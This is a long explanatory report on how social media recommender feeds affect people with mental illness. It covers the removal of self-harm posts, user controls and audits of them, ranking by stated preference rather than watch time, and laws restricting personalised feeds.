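Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the restrictions made social media safer. But 79 percent thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated, and about 90 percent of people who had lost posts about self-harm or mental health said the removal had harmed them at the time. People reacted particularly strongly when posts were removed for showing scars. Of the 1,027 people who answered about such removals, 58 percent called the experience extremely harmful and another 31 percent called it harmful. In focus groups before the survey, people described prom photographs that carried a warning because healed scars were visible.

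Warnings also had mixed effects. About a third of respondents said a warning specifically mentioning self-harm would make them less likely to look at a post, but almost 40 percent said it would make them more likely to. 89 percent thought blurring or labelling a post could draw more attention to the person who posted it.

A survey like this is much better at detecting the harms of removing posts than the benefits, because people notice when a platform takes down their photograph, while someone who would have imitated what was in a post has no way of knowing that the platform removed it before they saw it.

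The Australian survey allows a rough comparison between the benefits of posting about self-harm or suicide and the harms of seeing such posts. Of 145 people who had posted, 34 percent said it had helped them and 22 percent said it had been harmful. Posting had stopped 47 of them from harming themselves, they said, but had increased the urge in 38. Another question found that 91 people said they had harmed themselves as a result of content they saw. More people therefore reported serious harm from seeing posts than reported a serious benefit from writing them, largely because about 12 times as many people had seen such content as had posted it. But the survey doesn't show which posts caused the harm, and removing all of them would also take away a form of relief from some people at high risk.

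Of the people in that survey who had sought support on social media, 45 percent did so because it was free and easy to access, and 43 percent because they did not want to worry friends and family. Telling them to turn to someone close to them instead would not address the second reason.

More accurate software would separate harmful videos from supportive ones better, but only up to a point. Suppose a platform removes every video flagged as harmful by a classifier about as accurate as the one in the TikTok audit. If 250 of 1,000 mental health videos are harmful and the classifier flags 250, the platform would remove about 160 harmful videos and 90 that weren't harmful, and it would miss 90 harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. But no model can determine from a video alone whether the viewer is recovering steadily or has just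 relapsed.

Leaving everything up can also do harm. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compares conversations about eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok, and links weaker moderation on X to groups in which people encouraged one another's anorexia. The platforms differ in many ways besides moderation, so the comparison can't show that weaker moderation was the cause. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the complaints about removal as an argument for having no rules.

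A platform could also leave a post up for the author's followers while keeping it out of strangers' feeds. People who post for support would keep much of what they value, and far fewer vulnerable viewers would come across the post by accident. But some of the people Milton and colleagues interviewed first learned about their condition by coming across content accidentally. The platform would therefore still have to decide which posts about mental health strangers should see.

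## Can users steer their feeds?

Users often know things about their own state that a recommender system can't infer from a video. If they could tell the system, they might keep the posts that help them and get rid of the others. Platforms offer buttons, menus and resets for this purpose. Many users with a mental illness say these controls don't work, but some of the controls work well when researchers test them with automated accounts.

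### What users believe about their feeds

For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton and colleagues held seven design workshops between March and July 2024, each lasting about two hours with two to four participants. The 21 participants were adults who said they had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They wrote down things that happened when they used their feeds and placed each one on a board according to how often it happened and whether they liked its effect on their well-being. Then they sketched feeds they thought would suit them better.

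In the discussions, participants shared several folk theories, or informal, experience-based explanations of how a technology works. One, the theory of emotional mismatch, is that recommender systems treat all posts as emotionally equal. Participants described feeds that jumped from happy moments to messy break-ups, and one said that opening an app to a heavy video about mental health could affect their mood for the whole day. But participants didn't want a feed that always matched their mood, because surprises sometimes helped. One valued coming across other people's very specific experiences.

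According to the theory of algorithmic leakage, a feed reveals private information. Recommendations reflect what someone has watched, so anyone who sees the screen may guess that its owner has a mental illness. One participant expected people to judge them for it. Another had looked up symptoms and thought the search had affected their feed. Milton's earlier interviewees could watch mental health videos without following or posting anything, but that privacy lasts only while nobody else sees the feed.

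Participants also believed that companies knew their feeds were addictive and kept them that way to make money, which Milton and colleagues call the theory of corporate intentions. This belief affected how people took advice. One participant found a platform's reminders to take a break patronising, while another found similar messages helpful when they came from creators. In a related theory, engagement abuse, the recommender system uses every interaction to keep people engaged, regardless of what they meant by it or how this affects their well-being.

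Some of this is more accurate than the rest. Watch time does count even when the viewer dislikes the video, but at least on X, blocking, muting and reporting count against a post. The workshops also can't show what companies intend.

### Where control breaks down

Milton and colleagues use Donald Norman's action cycle, which he popularised in *The Design of Everyday Things*, to explain why feeds confuse people. In this model, a person has a goal, acts on it, and checks whether the action worked. With a good door, you can see whether to push or pull, and you know at once if you were right.

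Norman described two places where the cycle can fail. The gulf of execution is the gap between what people want to do and what the object lets them do. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling from the result whether they have reached their goal.

Milton and colleagues add emotions to this model. They use the term entanglement for users' inability to connect their actions, the changes in their feed and the effects on their feelings. Three forms of it belong to the gulf of execution:

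- Hiding is when users can't find any feature that does what they want. One participant's feed drifted from science and gardening to anti-vaccine videos, and they could find no way to reset it.
- Guessing is when several features might do the job and nothing indicates which one will. Some participants resorted to blocking creators to avoid a subject, which also removed videos they wanted.
- Flattening is when people use one feature for different purposes and the system treats them all alike. Participants thought that a comment correcting a false claim about mental illness counted as interest in such claims.

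The other three belong to the gulf of evaluation:

- Dangling is when users act and see no change. One participant blocked the same source about seven times and still saw its content.
- Overloading is when a single action has several effects, some of them unwanted. A participant who liked one psychology quotation found their timeline full of inspirational ones.
- Disempowering is when the feed changes and users have no feature to start or stop the change. One participant's feed suddenly lost its personalisation and went back to generic posts.

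The person in the first example wanted to reset their feed but couldn't, while the person in the last example had to retrain theirs after it was reset without their asking.

### One set of buttons for two jobs

Milton and colleagues suspect that these problems arose because companies merged social networks with recommender systems. Social networks already had buttons for interacting with other people, such as likes, comments and shares. Companies used data from these buttons to train the recommender systems and changed the interface very little.

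Suppose a user's friend posts about running a marathon after recovering from an eating disorder. Liking the post congratulates her, but it may also bring the user more videos about running, weight or recovery. By contrast, when companies added search to email, they gave it its own box and a clearly separate function.

The diagnosis fits likes, comments and shares well, but it fits watch time less well because watching a video isn't a way of communicating with other people. An app with no friends or comments could cause the same trouble if it ranked videos by how long people watched them.

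The evidence for the framework is also limited. Seventeen of the 21 participants were white, all had at least some college education, and their average age was 25.5. The researchers had no comparison group without mental illness, so they can't tell whether entanglement affects people with mental illness more than others. They also developed the framework late in the analysis, to reinterpret themes they had already found.

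A bigger limitation is that participants described what they believed the software did, and they may have been wrong. Someone who blocks an account and keeps seeing similar videos can't easily tell whether the block failed or other accounts are posting the same material. Researchers have to test the controls to find out which.

### What happens when automated accounts use the controls

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated TikTok accounts to simulate an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its subject, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in its "For You" feed, watching those on the subject and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting each made up 44.5 percent of the videos in their accounts' feeds, and fitness made up 38 percent. For accounts that skipped everything, the figures were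 8.5 percent for cooking and 1.5 percent for each of the others.

The researchers then copied an account's viewing history to several new accounts, creating near-identical users who could behave differently from that point on. In a test on cooking, two accounts followed each of three habits for another 200 videos.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
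|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Compared with watching, skipping cut the share of cooking videos by about half. Pressing the button cut it by 84 percent, to a level the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish from a feed with no personalisation. Cooking videos then made up 4.75 percent of the feed, or 19 videos out of 400, so each account pressed the button only about ten times. The accounts watched each of those videos before rejecting it, so an explicit "no" can outweigh watch time. This is encouraging for people who watch videos they would rather not see.

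Kaplan and colleagues then ran fifteen longer experiments, five for each subject. Pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten, with no clear difference in the other five. After 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching their subject. The researchers counted a "relapse" when one of these accounts received significantly more videos on the subject than a matching account that kept rejecting it.

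| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A feed should respond when people change their minds, so it isn't always a fault when content they had steered away from returns. Someone who takes up cooking again will be glad to see cooking videos again. But someone with an eating disorder who lingers on diet videos during a bad week may not have changed their mind, and the system could still bring the videos back because of those views.

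### Why users and audits disagree

Almost all the workshop participants said that features for showing disinterest didn't work. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a button can have a measurable effect and still fall short of what users expect. The accounts that pressed "Not Interested" still received nearly ten cooking videos out of 200, and people in one of the eating disorder studies by Griffiths and colleagues received about 200 TikTok videos a day. Someone who pressed the button to avoid videos about self-harm would hardly consider ten a day a success. Cooking is a common subject, though, and videos about a rarer one might drop further.

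The automated accounts also rejected every video their software identified as being on the subject, while a person might give up after pressing the button twice. The button is easy to miss because it appears only when users open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

Mental health videos may also be harder to remove than cooking videos. In the January 2026 audit, accounts that skipped mental health videos received far fewer of them, but the audit did not test the "Not Interested" button. *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) describes a Washington Post analysis of real users, in which nearly 900 Americans shared viewing histories covering 14.8 million videos. For each video, the Post counted how many of the previous 50 and the next 50 videos were on the same subject. It then compared the results for videos that people had watched at least 90 percent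 of with the results for videos they had skipped.

Undoing the effect of watching one video took an average of 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 skips for mental health. Suppose someone watches 35 of every 100 mental health videos to the end and skips the other 65. They would need 77 skips to cancel out the videos they watched, so they would see more mental health videos over time. With cat videos, the same habits would require only about 46 skips, so the videos would become rarer.

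TikTok told the newspaper that the analysis used an incomplete method that didn't reflect how the recommendation system works. The analysis also can't separate the feed's behaviour from the user's. If people watch mental health videos in bursts when they feel low, the number will rise after the first one partly because they keep watching. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the newspaper on related research, suggested that the subject may persist in feeds because people want to engage with it only some of the time.

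On YouTube, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested four kinds of button with automated accounts. "Not interested" worked best and removed 88 percent of unwanted recommendations from the home page on average. The paper also reports a survey of American adults, in which 56 percent knew that the button existed. Among those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it. If awareness is about the same among everyone who gets unwanted recommendations, a little under half of them have ever tried the button:

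$$0.56 \times 0.83 \approx 0.46$$

For many people, then, "hiding" may mean that a control exists and they have never heard of it.

The biggest gap in the research is Instagram. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) notes that researchers had audited neither Instagram nor YouTube Shorts, and argues that results from TikTok audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. The 84 and 88 percent figures are therefore best read as what these buttons could do at the time for a user who kept pressing them.

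Many people with a mental illness want to remove some videos on a subject and keep others, but neither audit tested this. The accounts rejected cooking as a whole. Someone who wants recovery stories without calorie counts needs a much finer distinction, and pressing "Not Interested" on the calorie counts might remove the recovery stories too.

### The controls available in late 2026

Instagram has added several controls since the workshops. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced a test of a tool for clearing the recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed, which is what the participant with the anti-vaccine videos had been looking for. But MacRumors' *Instagram Tests Recommendations Reset for Fresh Start* (2024) explains that the feed then personalises again based on what the user interacts with next. In Kaplan and colleagues' audit, new TikTok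 accounts had heavily personalised feeds within 200 videos. If Instagram personalises feeds at a similar speed, a reset will have a lasting benefit only if the user's viewing habits have changed. It also clears recommendations that the user liked.

A newer feature, "Your Algorithm", lets people add or remove interests. The choices apply to the main feed, Reels and Explore (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*). Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people still couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month, Instagram was testing new ways to reach the feature, but Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the tests didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

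In December 2026, Instagram began to let American teenagers opt out of algorithmic recommendations. They can set their main feed, Reels feed or both to show only accounts they follow, in order of posting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Parents who supervise an account can make this the default. Adults did not get the same option (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*), though those in the European Union already have a similar choice under the Digital Services Act.

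TikTok offered more controls as of December 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists the "not interested" button, keyword filters, a full reset and "Manage Topics", which adjusts how often 12 subjects appear, not including mental health.

These controls cannot separate supportive posts from harmful ones. Topic settings apply to a whole subject, and a feed of followed accounts removes all strangers' posts, whether they help or hurt. That feed also still shows posts from any harmful accounts the user follows.

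Researchers are trying out finer controls on Bluesky, which lets people build their own feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the main obstacle is people's difficulty describing the feed they want. Someone may ask for funny posts without considering how much sarcasm they can stand. In an experiment, 400 people first described their ideal feeds in writing. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose and subjects, and the kinds of post they would or wouldn't want. The others revised their descriptions alone with similar instructions.

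After the interview, 48 percent preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 29 percent preferred the old one and 23 percent had no preference. People who worked alone were almost evenly split. Being asked the right questions evidently helps, but about half the people interviewed did not prefer the new feed. The study measured which feed people preferred, and a preferred feed may still be bad for someone's symptoms.

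### Steering on a bad day

All these controls require the user to notice that the feed is making things worse, decide what to change, find the right button and keep using it. Depression makes each step harder because its symptoms include poor concentration and low energy. The workshop participants said they were exhausted from trying to remove posts that were already hurting them, and one complained of having to filter content that the algorithm was supposed to choose for them.

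People may also lack the will to steer their feeds away from harmful content when it matters most. A 17-year-old told Winstone and colleagues that she interacted more with self-harm videos when she felt worse. At those times, she might use a topic control to ask for more of them.

The objection doesn't show that people are better off without controls. The workshop participants asked for more of them, knowing how much effort the existing ones take, though Milton and colleagues acknowledge that a separate button for every wish would be stressful too. In *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed, and the larger sets didn't necessarily feel like more work. It mattered more whether people could check what a control had done and fix it if it was wrong, which is the problem Milton and colleagues call dangling. Popowski and colleagues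 found no significant mental burden or frustration from their interviews either. But neither study focused on people in distress, and a task that feels easy to a volunteer may be too much for someone who can barely get out of bed.

How often a control needs attention therefore matters. Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, advises parents to encourage teenagers to reset their feeds regularly, but someone in a long depression is likely to neglect this. Switching to a feed of followed accounts takes only one decision, which a person can make on a good day or a parent can make for them. But teenagers on Instagram can still open the recommended feed after making followed accounts their default, so they may go back to it on a bad night.

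Meta's settlement with US states, which led to the teenagers' opt-out, includes both choices for users and limits that apply automatically. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists prompts that let teenagers turn off autoplay and personalised feeds. It also lists a limit of 120 minutes a day across Instagram and Facebook, a block on access from midnight to 6 a.m., and pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use. Meta (2026) says that teenagers can't turn off the daily limit, and has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. EPIC, an American privacy group, considers the commitments an improvement but notes that many overlap with state laws or with features Meta already claimed to offer.

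Automatic limits protect people who are too unwell to protect themselves, but they restrict time, not content. A teenager could spend the two hours on diet videos, and the overnight block would shut out a teenager awake at 1 a.m. looking for someone who had felt the same way.

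## What a feed meant to serve well-being should optimise

Controls help only the people who use them, so the ranking that everyone gets by default matters more. To make that ranking serve users' well-being, a company would have to choose what the recommender system should maximise. Watch time is the easiest to measure, but people often watch things they later wish they hadn't.

### Why people watch more than they want to

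Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest eats nearly all of them, and the host refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from how much the guest ate. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted a refill.

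The host assumes what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues drop this assumption and model each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a thoughtful one that weighs the session against other uses of the time. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one, so the thoughtful side can end the session only when a video lacks that appeal.

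Suppose each video is worth *v* to a user who still wants to watch, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each video, *q* is the probability that the user still wants more, and *p* is the probability that the impulsive side carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". The average session then has this length and this benefit to the user:

$$\text{videos watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

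$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each equation, the first term covers the videos the user wanted and the second covers the unwanted ones that followed. The table uses invented values of *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, so the user wants ten videos on average.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Unwanted videos | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
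| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. In this example, that level is about 0.952, at which the user watches 30 videos after wanting ten. Any further increase makes the user quit. Up to that level, raising moreishness lengthens sessions, just as better videos would. The platform in this model is trying to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it can observe only what they do.

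Moreish videos can be good for users, since a very funny video may be both hard to leave and worth watching. If *v* rose steadily from 3 to 4 as moreishness rose from 0 to 1, the benefit would rise from 20 to a peak of about 25 at a moreishness of 0.68, then fall. So making a feed as dull as possible would also be a mistake.

In the model, whether reminders to take a break are useful depends on how moreish the feed is. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no value in itself and no pull on the user's impulsive side. In a feed with a moreishness of 0.95, the reminders would cut the session from 29 items to about 16 and raise the benefit from 1 to about 11. In a feed with no moreishness, they would lower the benefit from 20 to 17.

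Two of the model's assumptions fit poorly with mental illness. The first is that people correctly predict how much they will benefit on average, so anyone who would lose by visiting stays away. Someone who returns every night to a feed that makes them feel worse doesn't fit that assumption. The second is that the thoughtful side's wishes are the user's true interests. A person with anorexia may think carefully and still want more diet videos, so even a perfect measure of their stated preferences would be a poor measure of their well-being.

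### What companies have learned from other signals

Large platforms already rank partly by signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms surveyed users about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" A company asks a small sample of users, trains a model to predict the answers, and uses the predictions to rank posts for everyone.

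The most practical way to rank by stated preference is to predict what users would say about each post. This helps because watch time doesn't show whether a post comforted or dismayed the user. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, including predicted answers in the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 percent. The Twitter experiment in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* also suggests that ranking by stated preference would select less upsetting posts.

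The predictions are rough, though. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, users would rate posts in the top tenth of predictions only about 0.35 standard deviations above average. Such predictions could improve a feed of thousands of posts, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular video will upset a particular person.

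The choice of question also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison at Meta of three questions about recommended videos. Answers to one, which asked how likely users were to return to the platform to see more posts like this, raised the accuracy of predictions of who would come back the next day from 78 to 83 percent. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve the predictions.

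Bakhshi and colleagues then used predicted answers to the first question in a live ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percent. The drop in rejections is a good sign, but the question measures whether people intend to return, and someone who can't stop watching self-harm videos might truthfully answer "very likely".

Asking people later might be more informative. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the dating app Hinge surveys people about how their dates went, and Pinterest uses surveys to evaluate new ranking models before launch. A video app could similarly ask people the next morning whether they are glad they spent the evening on it.

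Changes to ranking have rarely had much effect on broad outcomes such as well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that the effects are usually below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had ranking changes meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" and users who had gone six months without them. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent but did not affect well-being. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". Protecting teenagers from unwanted messages from strangers, for example, is easier than making them happier in general.

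### Three videos and one weight

A company that adds stated value to its ranking has to decide how much it should count. Suppose a recommender system has three videos to choose from: a comedy sketch, someone's story of recovery, and a monologue by someone in distress. It predicts how long the user will watch each one and how highly the user would rate it if asked, and combines the two:

$$\text{score} = \text{watch time} + \text{weight} \times \text{value}$$

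| Video | Watch time | Value | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Recovery story | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Distress monologue | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Recovery story, in a bad week | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

If the feed ranks by watch time alone, the monologue comes first. The recovery story scores 0.4 lower on watch time but 0.5 higher on value, so it ranks above the monologue once the weight on value exceeds 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

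Now suppose that the user is having a bad week and finds stories of other people's progress discouraging. The value of the recovery story halves to 0.4, only 0.1 more than the monologue's, so the story ranks above the monologue only if the weight exceeds 4. The comedy overtakes the monologue at a weight of 3 and is the best choice for this user at any higher weight.

A weight of 1 therefore puts the recovery story first in an ordinary week and the monologue first in a bad one. A weight of 5 would put the most valued video first in both. But at that weight, an error of 0.12 in predicted value changes a video's score as much as the difference in watch time between the comedy and the monologue. The platform would rely heavily on its weakest predictions, even for people whose watch time was a good guide to what they liked. No single weight suits everyone, so the system needs a way to recognise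 when watch time should count for less.

### Searches for help and limits on heavy topics

One such sign is a search for help. In the January 2026 audit of TikTok, searching for help did not keep suicide and self-harm material out of the feeds. A platform could treat the search as a safety signal and, for the next few weeks, stop counting long views of distressing videos as a reason to recommend more of them.

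Changing how watch time counts is the essential part of this design. The audit suggests that if a platform only added searches to its other signals, a few evenings of watching could outweigh the searches.

The platform could act on fairly weak evidence because false alarms would do little harm. A student researching an essay on depression, for example, would see fewer bleak videos for a while. But the platform would also be keeping a record of who might be in distress, and would need strict limits on using that record for anything else, especially advertising. The audit shows why such a signal might be useful, but did not test one.

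A limit on heavy topics requires less knowledge about the user. Milton and colleagues give the example of a person who asks to see no more than ten videos a day on a heavy topic. In the audit, about 45 percent of the videos shown to engaged accounts were about mental health. Someone who watched 200 videos a day on such a feed would see about 90 mental health videos, so a limit of ten would remove nearly nine-tenths of them.

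A limit would also weaken a loop between distress and the feed. In the invented model of that loop, a constant stressor of 1 eventually raised distress to 5, and the share of distressing content rose to 7.5 on the same scale. If the platform capped that share at 2, distress would settle where:

$$\text{distress} = 0.5 \times \text{distress} + 0.2 \times 2 + 1 = 2.8$$

That is much closer to the 2.0 the person would reach if the feed had no effect. The cap works even if the person keeps watching every distressing video to the end, because watching them can no longer make the feed show more.

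Limits on harmful content can target the users who see the most of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender designed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 percent of users most exposed to it, regardless of the effect on average exposure. This approach suits eating disorder videos, which some people see far more often than others.

Limiting a whole topic would also remove comforting videos, but a platform could reduce that loss by limiting only unrequested recommendations. People could still search for the topic or visit an account they trust.

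### Separate feeds and buttons

Participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops proposed separate buttons for liking a post and for seeing more posts like it, two functions that platforms have combined. Liking a post would then send a message to a person without also instructing the recommender system. Some participants also wanted a "dislike" button, but one participant worried about its effect on creators' mental health. A platform could avoid that by keeping dislikes private.

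Other participants designed separate feeds. One wanted a mental health feed with memes, personal experiences and resources in one place. Another wanted to move content between feeds and switch feeds on or off. Milton and colleagues suggest building these feeds like browser tabs, each with its own model of the user's interests, so that watching bleak videos in one tab would not affect recommendations in the others.

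In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's thoughtful side decides whether to start a session but may lose control once the videos begin. This is another reason to think that choosing a tab could help, since it lets the user make one more decision before that happens.

The workshop participants did not use working versions of these designs, so there is no evidence yet that the designs improve well-being. Separate feeds are at least technically possible. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky users can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users.

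A bigger obstacle is that on most platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. But feedback from a few users can also help people who never give any. Facebook's users gave negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. When the company used such feedback to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly, the share of posts that users said were worth their time, or a similar measure based on their answers, rose by 3.3 percent.

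The main feed would still have to include some mental health content, because someone who has never suspected they have ADHD won't open an ADHD tab. Separate feeds would also need limits to stop a person from spending the whole evening in the bleakest one.

### Telling the platform about a bad day

Milton and colleagues propose that users tell the system about their mental state, which it can't infer from a video. For instance, a person might ask for comforting videos in the morning instead of emotionally heavy ones.

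The three-video example shows that this information could make the feed worse if the platform used it badly. At a weight of 1, the recovery story's score falls from 1.4 to 1.0 once the system accounts for the user's bad week, so the monologue, at 1.3, moves to the top. To prevent this, the system would also have to raise the weight on value, or ignore watch time for distressing videos, until the bad week ended.

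The design depends on people reporting how they feel at times when they may be least inclined to, and some would ask for darker videos. It would also create a sensitive record of users' moods, and workshop participants believed that platforms shared data with one another. A feed that turned cheerful whenever its user reported feeling low could reveal that mood to anyone who saw the screen.

Platforms could reduce the privacy risk by collecting less information. A button labelled "something light today" would give the recommender system most of the information it needs without recording a symptom or a diagnosis. The setting could be stored only on the user's phone and expire overnight. It would be less precise than a daily mood questionnaire, but it would reveal less if leaked.

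### Turning personalisation off

Legislators have mostly favoured a simpler approach, which is to let people avoid personalised feeds or to keep young people away from them.

| Law | What it requires | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling | In force, but users have to choose that feed |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Platforms need a parent's consent to give under-18s an "addictive feed" or night-time notifications | Due to take effect on 25 January 2027; under challenge in court |
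| California's SB 976 | Platforms need a parent's consent to give minors an "addictive feed" | Passed in 2024; a federal appeals court rejected most of a challenge in September 2025; the law sets January 2027 for age checks |
| Australia's minimum age | Major platforms must keep under-16s from having accounts | In force since December 2025 |

New York published its final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act in July 2026 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*). They cover platforms where at least 20 percent of user activity involves algorithmically personalised feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026).

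In November 2026, NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, asked a federal judge to block New York's law before it takes effect. The state says the rules give parents a say in whether platforms can use these features for children (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). NetChoice argues that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, 2026). The group had already sued over California's law in November 2024 (Techdirt, *NetChoice Sues California Once Again*, 2024).

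The EU and New York laws differ most in their defaults. According to an internal Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1 and 10 percent of users opted out of the ranked feed. The EU's rule therefore probably changes the feed for few people, while New York's could affect most teenagers whose parents don't give consent.

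These laws have produced little evidence so far about how personalisation affects symptoms. New York's has not taken effect, and Australia's removes a teenager's whole account, including messages and groups, so its results can't isolate the effect of ranking. The closest evidence still comes from experiments on adults, such as one on X by Gauthier and colleagues that found no significant change in well-being.

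Turning off personalisation can also remove useful filters, because companies use the same ranking to push down poor content. In a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, time-ordered feeds increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. In a long-running test on Twitter, time-ordered feeds showed about 8 percent more "marginally abusive" posts.

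A time-ordered feed is more convincing as an option users can easily switch to, or as a cautious default for children, than as the best feed for everyone. Losing strangers' posts may well be worthwhile for someone whose feed has filled with self-harm videos, but it may not be for a teenager who learns about panic attacks from a stranger because nobody at home will discuss them.

### Measuring whether it worked

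A company that changed its ranking to improve well-being would need to measure at least symptoms, social support and stated value, and report them separately because they can move in opposite directions. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, participants reported no change in their experience of social media, but their symptoms and loneliness increased. A single index could hide a result like that, because a gain on one measure can cancel out a loss on another.

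The measures also cover different periods. Asking people after a video can show whether they valued it, and asking the next day can show whether they regretted the session. Symptom questionnaires cover about two weeks, so experiments that use them need to run longer. Before such an experiment, the company could commit to abandoning the new ranking if symptoms rose by a set amount, however much people liked it.

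Users' ratings of whole sessions can help identify moreish feeds, meaning ones that are hard to stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if ratings rise with session length at first and then fall, the videos are probably valuable but moreish. However, people in a low mood may both scroll for longer and rate everything worse, so the pattern could reflect their mood more than the feed.

Because an average can hide large effects on a few people, the company should also report results for particular groups. It could start with people whose feeds contain the most eating disorder or self-harm videos, whom it can identify without asking for a diagnosis.

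Any measure that becomes a target will also attract attempts to game it:

- Companies can choose convenient questions. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop described experimenting with the wording of surveys to find questions that matched existing quality scores.
- Creators can imitate whatever the ranking rewards. If posts labelled as recovery rose in the feed, people who make diet videos would have a reason to use the label.
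- Users can report or block posts to push down views they dislike, and some already do.
- A platform can improve its average by losing the people it harms. Someone who has quit spends no regretted time on the app, and no longer answers its surveys.

Researchers can fix the last problem fairly simply by continuing to survey everyone who started the experiment, including those who leave, and comparing the groups as originally assigned. The other problems are harder to prevent, which is a good reason to use several measures and change the survey questions from time to time.

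Who does the measuring also matters. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that companies constantly run large experiments but usually don't disclose them, and let only a few outside researchers collaborate. Open platforms such as Bluesky let outsiders build and test feeds. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky in which 2,000 Americans each used one of three custom rankings for eight weeks. It concerned politics, but researchers could use the same method to study well-being. They would still need access to TikTok or Instagram to find out whether the results applied to short videos and the teenagers who watch them.

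### What it would cost

Engagement-based ranking is good for business. Cunningham and colleagues report that time-ordered feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20 percent and on Instagram by 10 percent over three months in 2020. Twitter users who had a time-ordered feed for years saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. A company that sells advertising would lose a lot of money if it switched everyone to a time-ordered feed.

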